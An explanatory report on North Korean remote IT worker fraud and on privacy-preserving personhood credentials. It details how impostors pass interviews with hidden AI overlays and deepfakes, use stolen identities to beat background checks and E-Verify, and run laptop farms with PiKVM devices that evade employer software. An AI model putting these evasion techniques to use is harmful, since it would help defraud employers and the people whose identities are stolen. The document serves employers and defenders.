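An employer takes a bigger risk on a remote worker than an AI company takes on a new account, because it sends the person a computer, gives them access to its systems and pays them every month. But it talks to them most days, so it has many more chances to notice that something is wrong. North Korea, which places its software developers in Western companies under other people's names, has probably tested employers' defenses harder than anyone else.

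### The North Korean scheme and what it earns

A United Nations resolution requires member states to send home North Koreans who earn money on their territory, with limited exceptions, so North Korea's developers abroad hide their nationality. Thousands of them work from China, Russia and other countries, usually posing as Americans. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, traces the scheme to around 2017 on freelance websites, where it went unnoticed for some time because the work was ordinary programming. On 31 July 2026, authorities in 11 countries warned companies about the scheme in the State Department and FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers*.

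Estimates of the scheme's earnings vary. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (Fisch, Junck and colleagues), a guide for employers from the law firm Skadden, cites a March 2024 United Nations document that put earnings at $250 million to $600 million a year. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), a similar guide from Holland & Knight, cites an estimate of $800 million.

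A criminal case allows a rough check of the UN's estimate. Christina Chapman kept employers' laptops running in her Arizona home from 2020 to 2023. *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates* (Lundin, 2026) reports that the workers she helped earned more than $17 million from 309 employers, or about $55,000 from each. At that average, it would take between 4,500 and 11,000 jobs a year to earn what the UN estimated. That is plausible for several thousand people who often hold more than one job, but the number of workers is also an estimate.

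The scheme also seems to be growing. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against it, found that the scheme's volume doubled in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's chief security officer said the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from being hired, and that the number rose 27% from one quarter to the next in 2025. Some of this growth may come from companies getting better at spotting these applicants.

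### Applications and interviews

In June 2025, one of these workers applied for a job at the investigations firm Nisos, claiming to be an AI architect in Florida. Nisos, working with law enforcement, pretended to be fooled and watched him for months. His cell of 22 operatives sent more than 170,000 applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 job offers from American companies, according to Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*.

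That is about one offer for every 2,200 applications. Nisos gives the application-to-offer rate as 0.35%, which doesn't fit these totals but would fit the interview-to-offer rate. Nisos says 13% of applications led to an interview, which makes about 22,000, and 76 offers is 0.34% of that.

If so, companies turned the cell down after more than 99% of its interviews. Some interviewers probably noticed something odd, and others may just have preferred another candidate. Each operative still got three or four offers by averaging about 25 applications a day. AI can tailor a CV to each advertisement in seconds, but cheap labour helps too. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), a notice dated 13 October, describes the workers paying freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to fill in applications by hand.

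The Florida applicant's CV repeated Nisos's job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that did not exist when he claimed to have used them. In the interviews his eyes moved across the screen as if he were reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was giving him answers. The interviewers then asked how a recent hurricane, which they had made up, had affected his home. He reported a little rain and wind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*. Nisos later learned that operatives put ChatGPT in a transparent window over the video call so they could read its answers while seeming to look at the interviewer.

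In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, security researchers Eldritch and García describe inventing a cryptocurrency start-up and using it to hire three suspected North Korean developers. One of them, "Jack Anderson", struggled with English and kept glancing off-screen, apparently at live translation software. When the software seemed to fail before his turn to speak in a daily meeting, he panicked, and the researchers excused him. They found the three through a recruiter they already suspected and did almost no vetting, so their study shows how such workers behave but not whether ordinary vetting would have stopped them.

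Some applicants use deepfake video. Pindrop, an information security company, interviewed a coder it calls "Ivan X", whose lip movements didn't match his voice. Eight days later he applied again under the same name through a different recruiter, but looked like a different person. Lundin reports that he dropped out of the second call and came back with a better fake.

Deepfakes may not be the most common method, because it is easier to alter a photograph to match a face than to alter a face on live video. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 interviewed a software engineer four times by video and confirmed that he matched the photograph on his application. He had edited the photograph to look like himself. Other North Korean workers put an accomplice on camera. According to CSIS, the accomplice blames technical trouble and moves the conversation to phone or chat, where the North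 Korean worker answers. The worker may also take control of the accomplice's computer to do a technical test.

### Papers, laptop and work

After the job offer, the worker needs identity documents. Nisos found operatives buying identity details from brokers on the messaging service Telegram for $20 to $200 an item. When Eldritch and García asked their three hires for identification, Jack sent a Texas driving licence and a valid Social Security number. The second said he lived in Texas but sent a Californian licence, and the image file contained traces of Google's Gemini, an AI model. The third sent a real photograph of a New York licence that belonged to somebody with a different name.

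Careless forgeries can still fool an employer. Huntress' *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* describes five probable North Korean workers whom the security company identified at its customers' businesses in 2026. Three posed as Chinese and worked for an Australian healthcare organisation. Two had passports that were issued a day apart and photographed eight minutes apart with the same model of phone. Their electricity bills, supposedly from China's state power company, contained links to a utility in Arizona.

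The employer then posts a laptop for the new hire, who is usually on another continent. A helper receives it and keeps it switched on and online so the worker can control it from abroad. A home or office where somebody does this for several laptops is called a laptop farm. Nisos sent its applicant a laptop rigged to spy on its surroundings, and the camera showed a closet stacked with computers, part of a network of about 40 devices.

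Huntress traced one such laptop's movements from the records on the machine. An IT contractor set it up on 24 July 2026, and it probably reached its destination on the 27th. On the 31st it connected to a travel router for many hours, as if someone were moving it again, and then to a home Wi-Fi network. About four hours later, somebody plugged in a PiKVM, a small device that lets a person control a computer over the internet. The laptop treats the PiKVM as a keyboard and screen, so the worker needs no remote-control software that the employer might detect. A few days later, a second device appeared that could feed any video into Zoom as if it came from the webcam.

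Many of these workers do at least some of the job they were hired for. Fisch and colleagues write that the workers often use AI to produce mediocre code, so that one person can hold several jobs without attracting complaints. The fake start-up's hires relied heavily on ChatGPT and still struggled. Others pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the work. The FBI warns that the workers almost always take data, because most of them must record their screens to show their superiors their work. Some have also extorted employers.

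### Helpers and pay

North Korean workers now depend more on facilitators because employers have got better at spotting them. Facilitators used to mostly host laptops, but the FBI now sees the workers paying Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify false identities, lend their social media accounts, and provide urine samples or fingerprints. The workers look for people in financial trouble, and Nisos found them recruiting on Reddit, Discord and adult webcam sites. They may claim to be East Asians who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They have also threatened facilitators who wanted to stop.

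American courts have given some of the facilitators long sentences.

| Defendant | Role | Scale | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | Hosted laptops at home | 309 employers | 8½ years |
| Kejia Wang | Ran laptop farms with stolen identities | More than 80 identities and 100 companies | 9 years |
| Zhenxing Wang | Same case | Same case | 7 years 8 months |
| Oleksandr Didenko | Rented out identities and paid people to host laptops | About 40 companies | 5 years |
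| Two Americans, sentenced by May 2026 | Hosted laptops at home | | 18 months |

Data Privacy + Security Insider (2026) reports the sentences in the Wang case, which the Justice Department announced in April.

Chapman received $176,850 in fees, about 1% of what the workers earned. People who do more than provide space in their homes can get much more. Nisos found operatives offering $300 to take a drug test, and half the salary to an American who would pose as the employee while the operative did the work.

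The FBI estimates that the North Korean government receives 85% to 90% of the revenue. That can't be a share of the whole salary when an American helper keeps half, so either equal splits are rare or the estimate covers only what is left after paying helpers. In the second case, if a job pays $100,000 and the American takes $50,000, the state would get $42,500 to $45,000 and the worker $5,000 to $7,500. The workers have little choice in this, and a South Korean organisation quoted by Fortune called their conditions "comparable to modern slavery".

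Workers often give the employer a third party's bank account, and the third party forwards the pay for a fee. Others ask to be paid in cryptocurrency. The State Department and FBI list both as warning signs, along with an account holder whose name differs from the employee's.

### Ordinary stand-ins

Many job seekers who cheat have no connection to a government. In ordinary proxy interviewing, a candidate pays a more skilled person to take the interview, then does the job themselves. The candidate uses their real name but deceives the employer about their skill. The employer may get a bad programmer, but it knows whom to dismiss or sue.

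In the North Korean scheme, the worker uses someone else's identity for as long as the job lasts, and the employer has nobody to hold responsible except perhaps a facilitator. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary proxy interviewing, because in both cases the person who starts work may not be the person who was interviewed. North Koreans also hire freelancers to do interviews for them, so an employer may correctly identify a proxy from Lagos and never learn who paid him. The FBI acknowledges that North Korean involvement can be hard to discern in such cases. It says no other country has put state resources into this kind of employment fraud.

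Employers can find better evidence after hiring. Investigators connect workers to North Korea through details that several cases share, such as email addresses that follow the same pattern or the use of Astrill VPN, a service that disguises a user's location. Huntress noticed that the three workers in Australia were busiest at midnight UTC, which is 9 am in North Korea but also 8 am in China and mid-morning in Sydney, so the timing is weak evidence by itself.

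An employer can suspend a worker for using a false identity without first establishing whether the worker is North Korean. That question matters more afterwards, because American sanctions apply even to employers who did not know they were paying a North Korean. State law may also require the employer to pay final wages that sanctions law may forbid. Fisch and colleagues note that neither the Justice Department nor the Treasury's sanctions office has brought a case against an employer for hiring one of these workers by mistake. The government has treated such companies as victims, though it expects them to be careful.

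### Why background checks come back clean

A background check starts with the name, birth date and Social Security number that an applicant provides. The checking company uses those details to look up criminal records, past jobs and degrees. If the applicant stole the details, the results are accurate but describe the victim, so an impostor can pass by using the identity of someone with a steady career and no convictions.

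KnowBe4's engineer passed his background check this way in 2024. KnowBe4 later judged the check inadequate because the names on his papers were inconsistent and the company had contacted his references only by email. Its security team cut him off within about 25 minutes because he loaded malware as soon as he logged in to his new laptop.

A background check therefore shows that somebody with these details and history exists, but not that the applicant is that person. References could help, since a former manager would know what the real employee looked and sounded like, but Nisos found operatives acting as references for one another's invented careers. Employers can avoid this by looking up a past employer's phone number themselves instead of using the one on the CV. They can also ask the former manager to describe the person or join a short video call.

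A synthetic identity may do worse on these checks than a stolen one, because no university or employer will have a record of the person. This is probably one reason the workers favour real identities.

### Form I-9 and E-Verify

Under a 1986 law, American employers must examine documents that show each new employee's identity and right to work in the country, and record the result on Form I-9. An employee can present a passport, which proves both, or a combination such as a driving licence and a Social Security card. The employer has to accept documents that look genuine. The Congressional Research Service's *Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification* (2016) concludes that good forgeries were easy to get and effectively undermined the process.

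Congress responded by creating E-Verify, a federal system that began as a pilot in the 1990s. An employer enters the details from Form I-9, and the system compares them with Social Security Administration and Department of Homeland Security records. Some states and many federal contracts require E-Verify, but it is optional for many employers. It catches an invented name or number, much as eCBSV does for lenders, but it approves details that belong to a real person who is allowed to work.

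The research firm Westat evaluated E-Verify for U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that runs it. Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (December 2009) covers cases from September 2007 to June 2008. It estimated that E-Verify had wrongly approved about 54% of the unauthorised workers it checked, mainly because of identity fraud, as FCW reported in *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010). The wrongly approved workers were about 3.3% of all cases, so roughly 6% of the people checked were unauthorised.

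Janet Napolitano, then Secretary of Homeland Security, told a House hearing in February 2010 that she doubted the 54% figure, according to Foster Global (2010). It is an estimate, because nobody had a list of who was unauthorised. Somebody with a complete set of a real person's details had a better than 54% chance of passing, because the average presumably includes people who were caught after making up a number. In 2009, USCIS attributed nearly 90% of wrong approvals to stolen or substituted identities, including altered documents, according to Truescreen (2021).

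No later evaluation seems to have repeated the measurement. Westat studied the system again in 2012, but mostly to measure errors affecting people who were allowed to work. USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* reports that 0.3% of authorised workers first received a mismatch, and that about 94% of final rejections were correct. Neither number measures how often impostors passed. Testimony to a House committee in December 2025, published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats, still relied on the 2012 study for error rates.

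USCIS has improved E-Verify since the 54% estimate. In 2010 the system began showing employers the photograph on file for a US passport to compare with the document, as it already did for green cards and work permits. In 2011 it began checking some driving licences against state records. But the employee chooses which documents to present, and most present a driving licence, for which E-Verify has no photograph. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021) also found that the system had approved about 613,000 people without the licence check that USCIS's rules required. In September 2025 the Center for Immigration Studies, an advocacy group, was still asking Congress to make states share their licence photographs.

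An impostor who puts his own picture on a copy of a real person's licence can therefore still pass. Huntress may have found an example in August 2026. A recently hired sales and marketing employee had identity documents with valid numbers and an altered photograph, and his browsing history suggested he had used them for Form I-9. Huntress also found a mugshot of a man with the same full name and birth date but a different face.

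E-Verify also approves rented identities, and correctly, since the lender really does have the right to work.

### Seeing the applicant

On live video, an employer can compare a candidate's face with their ID, which neither a background check nor E-Verify does. In 2025 the FBI advised employers to make sure nothing obscures the candidate's face, and to ask the candidate to make simple movements and give details about where they live. Questions a candidate can't prepare for seem to work well, as Nisos's question about a made-up hurricane did, because an AI assistant will usually answer as if a false premise were true unless it can check the news.

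Meeting in person rules out deepfakes. The July 2026 alert recommends in-person interviews, and some large companies, including Google, have brought them back. The cost is modest for a well-paid job. A $1,000 trip for a finalist equals 1% of the first year's salary in a job that pays $100,000. The expense would be a much bigger burden on a company that hires freelancers for a week at a time.

Even an in-person meeting shows only that a particular person came to the interview. The same alert warns that North Koreans are increasingly likely to send proxies to these meetings. A fingerprint check likewise shows only that the person who gave the prints has no criminal record, and the FBI has seen workers pay other people to provide fingerprints.

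Employers could check that the same person keeps turning up by comparing the face at the interview with the one that collects the laptop and the one in team meetings a month later. A facilitator would then have to attend every meeting, which is harder for the North Koreans to arrange than a single appearance. Vong's employer had the two screenshots that could have exposed him, but evidently nobody compared them in time. Employers who use face-matching software would have to follow state laws on biometric data, but a manager who attended the interview can make the comparison without it.

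### Delivering the laptop

After its 2024 incident, KnowBe4 stopped posting laptops to people's homes. It now sends them to a collection point, such as a parcel shop near the address on the application, where the new employee must show photo ID. KnowBe4's founder thinks this step would have prevented the fraud. That seems right if the impostor has only stolen someone's details, because he would need a person near the victim's address who could pass for the victim.

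The delivery address can also be a warning sign. Nisos's applicant wanted his laptop sent to an address that matched neither his CV nor the home of the Floridian whose identity he was using. A mismatch like this is easy to check for, though it can also happen when someone is moving house.

A checked delivery shows only where the laptop was on one day. The laptop that Huntress traced seems to have reached its first destination without trouble and moved on four days later. A facilitator who rents out his identity can collect the laptop with his own licence and plug it in at his real address. Fisch and colleagues suggest asking new employees to read out the laptop's serial number to confirm they have it, and having them sign in with a physical security key. A worker abroad would need the facilitator to be available for both checks, which is inconvenient but manageable if the facilitator lives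 with the laptop.

### Monitoring the device and the network

An employer that owns the laptop can see what people connect to it and install on it. Windows keeps a record when someone plugs in a new device, and in the Huntress cases the PiKVM appeared in that record. After finding the first one in August 2026, Huntress searched its other customers' computers for the same hardware and found another suspected worker, 13 days into the job. This search takes little effort and can cover thousands of machines. Presumably a worker who knows about it could disguise the device's name, or use a method the FBI describes, in which a second laptop controls the employer's.

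Typing delays can also reveal that a worker is far from their company laptop. Amazon investigated a systems administrator whose laptop was in Arizona because the keystrokes reached its systems in Seattle slightly later than they should have. The State Department and FBI recommend looking for workers who stay logged in unusually long or seem like different people at different times of day, since impostors often work in teams.

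The laptop's internet address is much less useful, because a laptop farm is set up to make it look right. According to the FBI, the workers have also moved to more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that losing a farm does less damage. Searching for employees who share an address will therefore find fewer impostors than it used to. Combining records from several employers might still expose a facilitator who hosts one laptop for each, but employers don't usually share these records.

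All of this happens after the worker has access to the company's systems. KnowBe4's engineer had 25 minutes on a restricted laptop and got nothing, but someone with broad permissions could have taken a lot. Limiting what new employees can access for the first few weeks reduces the damage an impostor can do before being caught.

A company that gets its programmers from a staffing agency depends on the agency's interviews and checks, and the FBI (2025) describes contract work as a common way in for impostors. The company could ask the agency to let it meet each worker, and could monitor the workers' devices itself.

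### Identity in depth

The FBI recommends "identity in depth", several layers of checks that continue for as long as someone is employed, because it does not think employers can reliably identify these workers from a single sign. The name comes from a computer security principle that each defence should be designed as if the others may fail. Human resources might know that an employee changed bank accounts twice in a month. The IT department might know that he installed remote-control software, and his manager might know that his camera never works. Each fact could have an innocent explanation, and no department would act on one of them alone, but together they justify a closer look.

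Huntress's five cases give some support to this approach. The Australian organisation suspected its three employees before it called Huntress in, partly because they signed in through Astrill. Another security firm tipped off the second employer, which mentioned only after the investigation that the employee disliked appearing on camera and had refused to show his room. The company might have acted sooner if somebody had connected those two facts with the laptop's movements. All five got through hiring, but that is partly because Huntress looks at people who already have jobs, so impostors caught at interview would not appear among its cases.

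The FBI also warns that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which could harm real employees and screen out qualified applicants. As with face checks, a strict rule will mostly flag honest people, because they far outnumber impostors in most workforces. Warning signs also tend to appear together for ordinary reasons. Someone who has just moved, for example, will have a new address, a new internet connection and perhaps a new bank.

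Impostors may be fairly common among applicants for a remote programming job and much rarer among long-serving staff. One cell of 22 people sent 170,000 applications. It therefore makes sense to ask applicants for more proof of identity, which takes an honest person a little time, and to require stronger evidence before suspending an employee, who could lose their livelihood.

Welling and colleagues advise employers to expect dismissed workers to apply again under other names, with CVs that fit the company unusually well because the applicants have already worked there. Reused details such as a delivery address, bank account or portfolio can connect the new application to the old one.

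### Screening without discriminating

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to choose staff by race or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act also forbids discrimination by citizenship status and unfair demands for documents during the I-9 process. An employer that asked for extra identification only from applicants with Korean surnames, or only after hearing an accent, could break these laws even if it was genuinely worried about fraud.

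Welling and colleagues recommend applying the same checks to everyone in similar roles, relying on facts such as a mismatched address or unauthorised software, and writing down the reasons for each decision. Employers may not insist on a particular document for Form I-9, and foreigners with permission to work don't have a US passport. This makes it hard to act on the FBI's suggestion that requiring a US passport can make things harder for impostors, although the requirement can help because E-Verify has the passport photograph. Employers would be safer running a separate identity check for everyone in sensitive remote jobs and accepting several kinds of document.

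The July alert also lists unnatural language in a profile as a warning sign if the applicant claims to come from a country where people speak that language. Many immigrants write imperfect English, so an employer who relies heavily on this sign could easily end up discriminating. It is also a poor test because, as the alert acknowledges, AI now writes fluent profiles.

Lists of suspicious names have a similar problem. The FBI considers them unreliable, and a name on one may belong to an American whose identity somebody stole. That person could then lose job offers because of a fraud they know nothing about.

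Screening by origin would also miss most of the people involved. The person on camera may be an American paid by the hour, and a freelancer in Pakistan may write the code. A filter for Korean names would have let through all three of the start-up's hires, who called themselves Jack Anderson, Angelo Espree and Lucas Theo.

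## Credentials that prove a fact without revealing a name

An employer has to know whom it has hired, but many websites need to know much less. A forum may only want to stop one person from running fifty accounts, and a betting site has to keep out children. A site that asks for a photograph of a passport also collects the visitor's name, birthplace and passport number, which it doesn't need and then has to protect. A well-designed digital credential can prove the one fact the site needs without revealing the rest.

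### Issuer, holder and verifier

The issuer of a credential, such as a state licensing office, checks a person's details and signs a digital statement about them with a secret key. The holder keeps the statement on a phone, and a verifier, such as a website, asks for proof of something in it. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, so the verifier doesn't need to contact the issuer, and the issuer need not learn where people use their credentials.

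To let the holder reveal one fact at a time, the issuer combines each fact with a random number and puts the result through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and is practically impossible to reverse. The issuer then signs the list of codes. A woman who wants to prove her age sends the website the signed list, the statement "over 18" and the random number that goes with it. The website repeats the calculation, finds the code on the list and checks the signature. It can't work out her name or address from their codes. Her phone also has to answer a new challenge from the website with a key that the issuer tied to the credential, so a thief can't use a copy of the credential.

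This hides her name, but she sends the same signed list to every website, so two websites that compare records can see that they had the same visitor. *Clear Human Web* describes two remedies. In the first, the issuer gives her a batch of copies with different codes, and her phone uses each copy once. Websites can't match the copies to each other, but the issuer made them all and could help a website identify her.

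The other remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a person could prove that they hold a document with a particular licensing office's valid signature and that it says they are over 18. One such scheme, Longfellow, takes less than a second on a phone and works with the file format that mobile driving licences already use, so issuers don't have to change anything.

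### A pseudonym for each service

Proof of age doesn't stop one adult from opening fifty accounts. On some platforms, duplicate accounts seem to be a bigger problem than accounts for people who don't exist. Meta estimates that duplicate accounts make up about 10% of its monthly users and false accounts about 4%.

A service can limit accounts per person without learning anyone's name if each person's phone calculates a pseudonym for it. The phone holds a secret number k. When its owner visits a service named s, the phone calculates the pseudonym p = f(k, s). The function f always gives the same p for the same k and s, and nobody can work back from p to k. To anyone who doesn't know k, the pseudonyms for two services look unrelated. Cryptographers call such a value a nullifier, and it resembles older methods for stopping people from spending a digital coin twice.

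In the scheme Adler and colleagues sketch, the phone generates a secret k and a matching public key at enrolment. The issuer checks that it hasn't already enrolled this person, perhaps by looking at a passport, and adds the public key to a list of valid keys. It can record that the passport has been used without recording which key was added. When the owner joins a forum, the phone sends a pseudonym p with a zero-knowledge proof that "I know the secret behind one of the keys on the list, and p is what that secret gives for this forum". The forum learns that somebody on the list has joined, and it can recognise them if they come back.

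Suppose the forum bans p for posting scams. The scammer returns with a new email address and a different internet connection, but his phone calculates the same p, and the forum refuses him. If he makes up another p, the proof fails. If he asks for a second credential, the issuer finds his passport in its records. He can still join other services, such as a marketplace, because f(k, marketplace) is a different number and the marketplace can't tell that the forum banned him. This separation between services also protects honest users' privacy.

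The scheme depends on k being long, random and known only to the phone. If k were the passport number, a forum could calculate p for every possible passport number until one matched. An issuer that knew k could calculate the holder's pseudonym at any service.

Someone who loses a phone needs a replacement credential, but its new secret produces new pseudonyms everywhere, so a banned user could falsely report a lost phone to escape a ban. The issuer can't carry the ban over because it doesn't know any of the user's pseudonyms. It can make replacements slow or rare, but this hurts people who really have lost their phones. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement weakens the limit of one credential per person.

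### The personhood credential proposal and its critics

Adler and colleagues want each issuer to give a person no more than one credential, and either to make credentials expire or to confirm regularly that the original holder still has them. People must also be able to use services under pseudonyms that nobody can link, even if the issuer and the services pool their records.

The proposal leaves the method of enrolment open. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, a company could scan irises, or members of a community could vouch for one another, though someone with several separate circles of friends might get several credentials that way. Adler and colleagues want several issuers to compete, because a single issuer could set terms that nobody could refuse. But this loosens the limit on accounts per person. If a forum accepts five issuers, a person who enrols with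 all of them can open five accounts that the forum can't link, though five is still far better than 5,000.

Adler and colleagues also list what could go wrong. Some people have no official papers, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Readers may dismiss anything from an unverified account, and people may keep quiet because they doubt their pseudonyms are safe. An issuer could secretly create credentials for its own use. A dishonest website could ask visitors to upload a passport, supposedly to renew a credential. Services would also gain power over their users, since someone banned by mistake would find it as hard to return as a scammer would.

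*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) objects that virtually no test of humanity works for everyone, since some people have no iris to scan. It also argues that people without a workable alternative can't validly consent, and that errors with biometric data can shut someone out permanently because nobody can change their iris. Adler and colleagues expect less exclusion if services ask for credentials only for extra features, but a forum that hides posts from unverified accounts makes the credential nearly compulsory.

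*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) goes further and objects to official identity as a foundation. It argues that people can be excluded from an identity system, lose their identity, or have it stolen or coerced from them, and should not lose their right to take part online as a result. One alternative it considers is the "pseudonym party", where people gather in person at the same time and each receive one credential, since nobody can be in two places at once. This needs no documents, but everyone has to attend in person, and do so repeatedly if the credentials expire.

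### Wallets, mobile licences and World ID in 2026

European Union law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds official credentials, by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of the 27 members would miss the deadline. On 26 October, three wallets were in production, eight were in public pilots and 22 were in closed pilots, according to *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker that also covers countries outside the EU. A Latvian official expects the country's wallet in the first half of 2027, partly because the European Commission is still working on the certification requirements (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang's *Germany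 unveils national EUDI wallet ‘d-you’* (2026)).

The first wallets will protect privacy less than the cryptography allows. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallets could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026). The Commission has published specifications for zero-knowledge proofs, but according to *Clear Human Web*, the reference app that shows governments how to build a wallet leaves the proofs switched off.

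Wallets must generate a separate pseudonym for each service that asks, but the current design lets a user hold several at one service and delete them. If a forum banned one, the user could delete it and create another. The wallet's technical framework leaves a per-person limit as a requirement for later.

From 24 December, organisations will have to register before requesting information from a wallet. This discourages intrusive requests but would burden small websites. Under the EU's separate age-verification system, one provider checks a person's age and issues a batch of anonymous proofs, which websites can accept without registering. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make this system available by the end of the year.

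The United States has no national digital identity wallet. More than a dozen states had begun issuing mobile driving licences by 2025, and many airports accept them at security. Holders can prove their age without showing their address, but the licences don't generate pseudonyms. A website that wants to limit each person to one account would have to ask for something like the licence number, which identifies the holder. OpenAI and Anthropic don't accept mobile licences.

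World, formerly Worldcoin, has come closest to putting the pseudonym scheme into practice. People enrol by having their irises scanned by a device called the Orb, and their phones can then give each service a zero-knowledge proof and a pseudonym. By World's count, it has verified about 18 million people. In October 2026 it released its identity app in more than 150 countries, but its main credential, Proof of Human, still requires a visit to an Orb (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). It began offering its tools to banks the same month, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

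Regulators have repeatedly acted against World. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Hong Kong's did the same that May. In January 2025 Brazil barred it from paying people for iris scans, saying that payment interferes with free consent. Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025. Governments elsewhere have lifted some of their restrictions. World's cryptography doesn't resolve these complaints, most of which concern how the company enrolled people.

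| | Who vouches for the holder | Reach | Can a service enforce one anonymous account per person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU wallet | A member state | Three in production in October 2026 | Not yet, because users can delete pseudonyms and make new ones |
| Mobile driving licence | An American state | More than a dozen states by 2025 | No, it would have to ask for identifying details |
| World ID | A private company, from an iris scan | About 18 million people | Yes, if the holder has not lent the credential |

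### Selling and lending credentials

The best evidence on lending comes from Idena, a cryptocurrency network that tried to give each human one account. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes, so hardly anyone could do it for more than two accounts. Those who passed earned cryptocurrency worth between $2 and $14 for about half an hour's work.

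Bots failed the puzzles throughout this period, so Idena established that real people were taking them. But operators whom Ohlhaver and colleagues call "puppeteers" were paying many of those people to pass the tests and hand over their secret keys. By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of accounts and collected almost half of the rewards, though they made up less than 0.6% of the separate people and groups on the network. Three of them controlled about 19% of accounts.

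Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its currency, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. Idena paid people for having an account, which made the accounts unusually attractive to rent. The trade in Worldcoin identities and AI accounts suggests that resellers pay for accounts that give access to an AI model, though few people would pay for a stranger's login to a gardening forum.

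Idena defended against outright account sales by locking up 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the secret key could withdraw the locked money, but doing so cancelled the account's verified status. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the money and leave the buyer with a worthless account. This seems to have discouraged sales, but a puppeteer who kept paying the same person faced less of this risk.

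Per-person limits still reduce the damage from rented credentials. *Clear Human Web* notes that a person can rent out only the accounts they were entitled to open. If people also have to renew their credentials, an operator who rents thousands of credentials has to maintain an arrangement with every lender.

### Weak issuers and missing names

A credential is only as reliable as the issuer's enrolment check. If the issuer accepts a photograph of a passport and a selfie, a fraudster can get a credential with a forged passport and a deepfake. That credential then works at every service that trusts the issuer, which makes a successful forgery more rewarding. If the forgery costs $100 and the fraudster uses the credential at ten services, each account costs $10.

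A dishonest or careless issuer can also sign credentials for people who don't exist. A service that discovers this can stop accepting the issuer, but that locks out the issuer's honest customers too. The service may not discover it, because the credentials reveal nothing that distinguishes real holders from fake ones.

Unlinkable pseudonyms also make it harder to trace account networks that spread across several companies. If customers signed up with only a personhood credential, two companies couldn't use it to tell that they had banned the same person.

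A more basic limit is that proof of personhood doesn't identify anyone who can be held responsible for what the account does. Banning the account is enough for a forum dealing with a nuisance, but it doesn't help a bank recover a $15,000 loan or a fraud victim sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that legal claims over harm caused by an AI agent usually depend on identifying the person behind it, which a personhood credential alone can't do. The threat of losing an account is also a weak deterrent when someone could do serious damage by using it once.

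### Hardware, expiry and escrow

One way to deter people from selling credentials is to keep the secret key in a phone chip that never releases it. The holder can't sell a copy, but can still hand over the phone or keep it and approve each request for the buyer. The second arrangement resembles a laptop farm, and Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever people can lend credentials discreetly. Tying a credential to a phone adds the cost of the phone to every rented identity, but it also excludes people whose phones lack the chip. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (2025) counts harm to people without high-end devices as a sign of a riskier system.

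Expiry limits how long a stolen or sold credential stays useful. The issuer can require the original holder to come back every few months, ideally in person. Short lifetimes also reduce the need to cancel individual credentials, and cancelling them can reveal private information. For example, a website that learns a state has cancelled someone's driving licence may guess that they were caught drink-driving. But honest people have to keep renewing, and renewal doesn't necessarily stop people who are paid to do it. Idena's participants renewed every few weeks for whoever was paying them. If renewal gives holders a new secret, it also lifts any bans on them.

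Escrow hides the holder's name from a service but allows it to be recovered later. The issuer includes the name in the credential, and a separate body, the escrow agent, publishes a key for encrypting messages that only the agent can read. When the holder joins a service, their phone encrypts the name with that key and proves, in zero knowledge, that the encrypted name is the one the issuer signed. The service stores the encrypted name but can't read it. If a court later orders the agent to identify an account, the agent decrypts only that account's name.

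An escrow agent that can identify one account holder can identify all of them, so it becomes a target for hackers and for governments that want to identify their critics. Splitting the agent's key among, say, five institutions and requiring three of them to cooperate reduces this risk but makes urgent cases slower. A court could also widen the list of offences later without users having any say. Adler and colleagues require that nobody can trace a holder even if issuers and services collude, so a credential with escrow would fail at least the spirit of their definition.

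Escrow also reveals only the name the issuer checked, which for a rented identity is the lender's. It would have given investigators Vong's name but not the name of the man in Shenyang. If the lender is a poor person in another country, the court order would probably achieve very little.

### Delegation to AI agents

*Clear Human Web*'s design lets an AI agent or any other program use its owner's proofs within the owner's limit, and the website can't tell whether the program or its owner is visiting. Adler and colleagues suggest an agent could show that it acts for the holder of a personhood credential. If the agent misbehaved, the service could suspend that person's right to vouch for agents.

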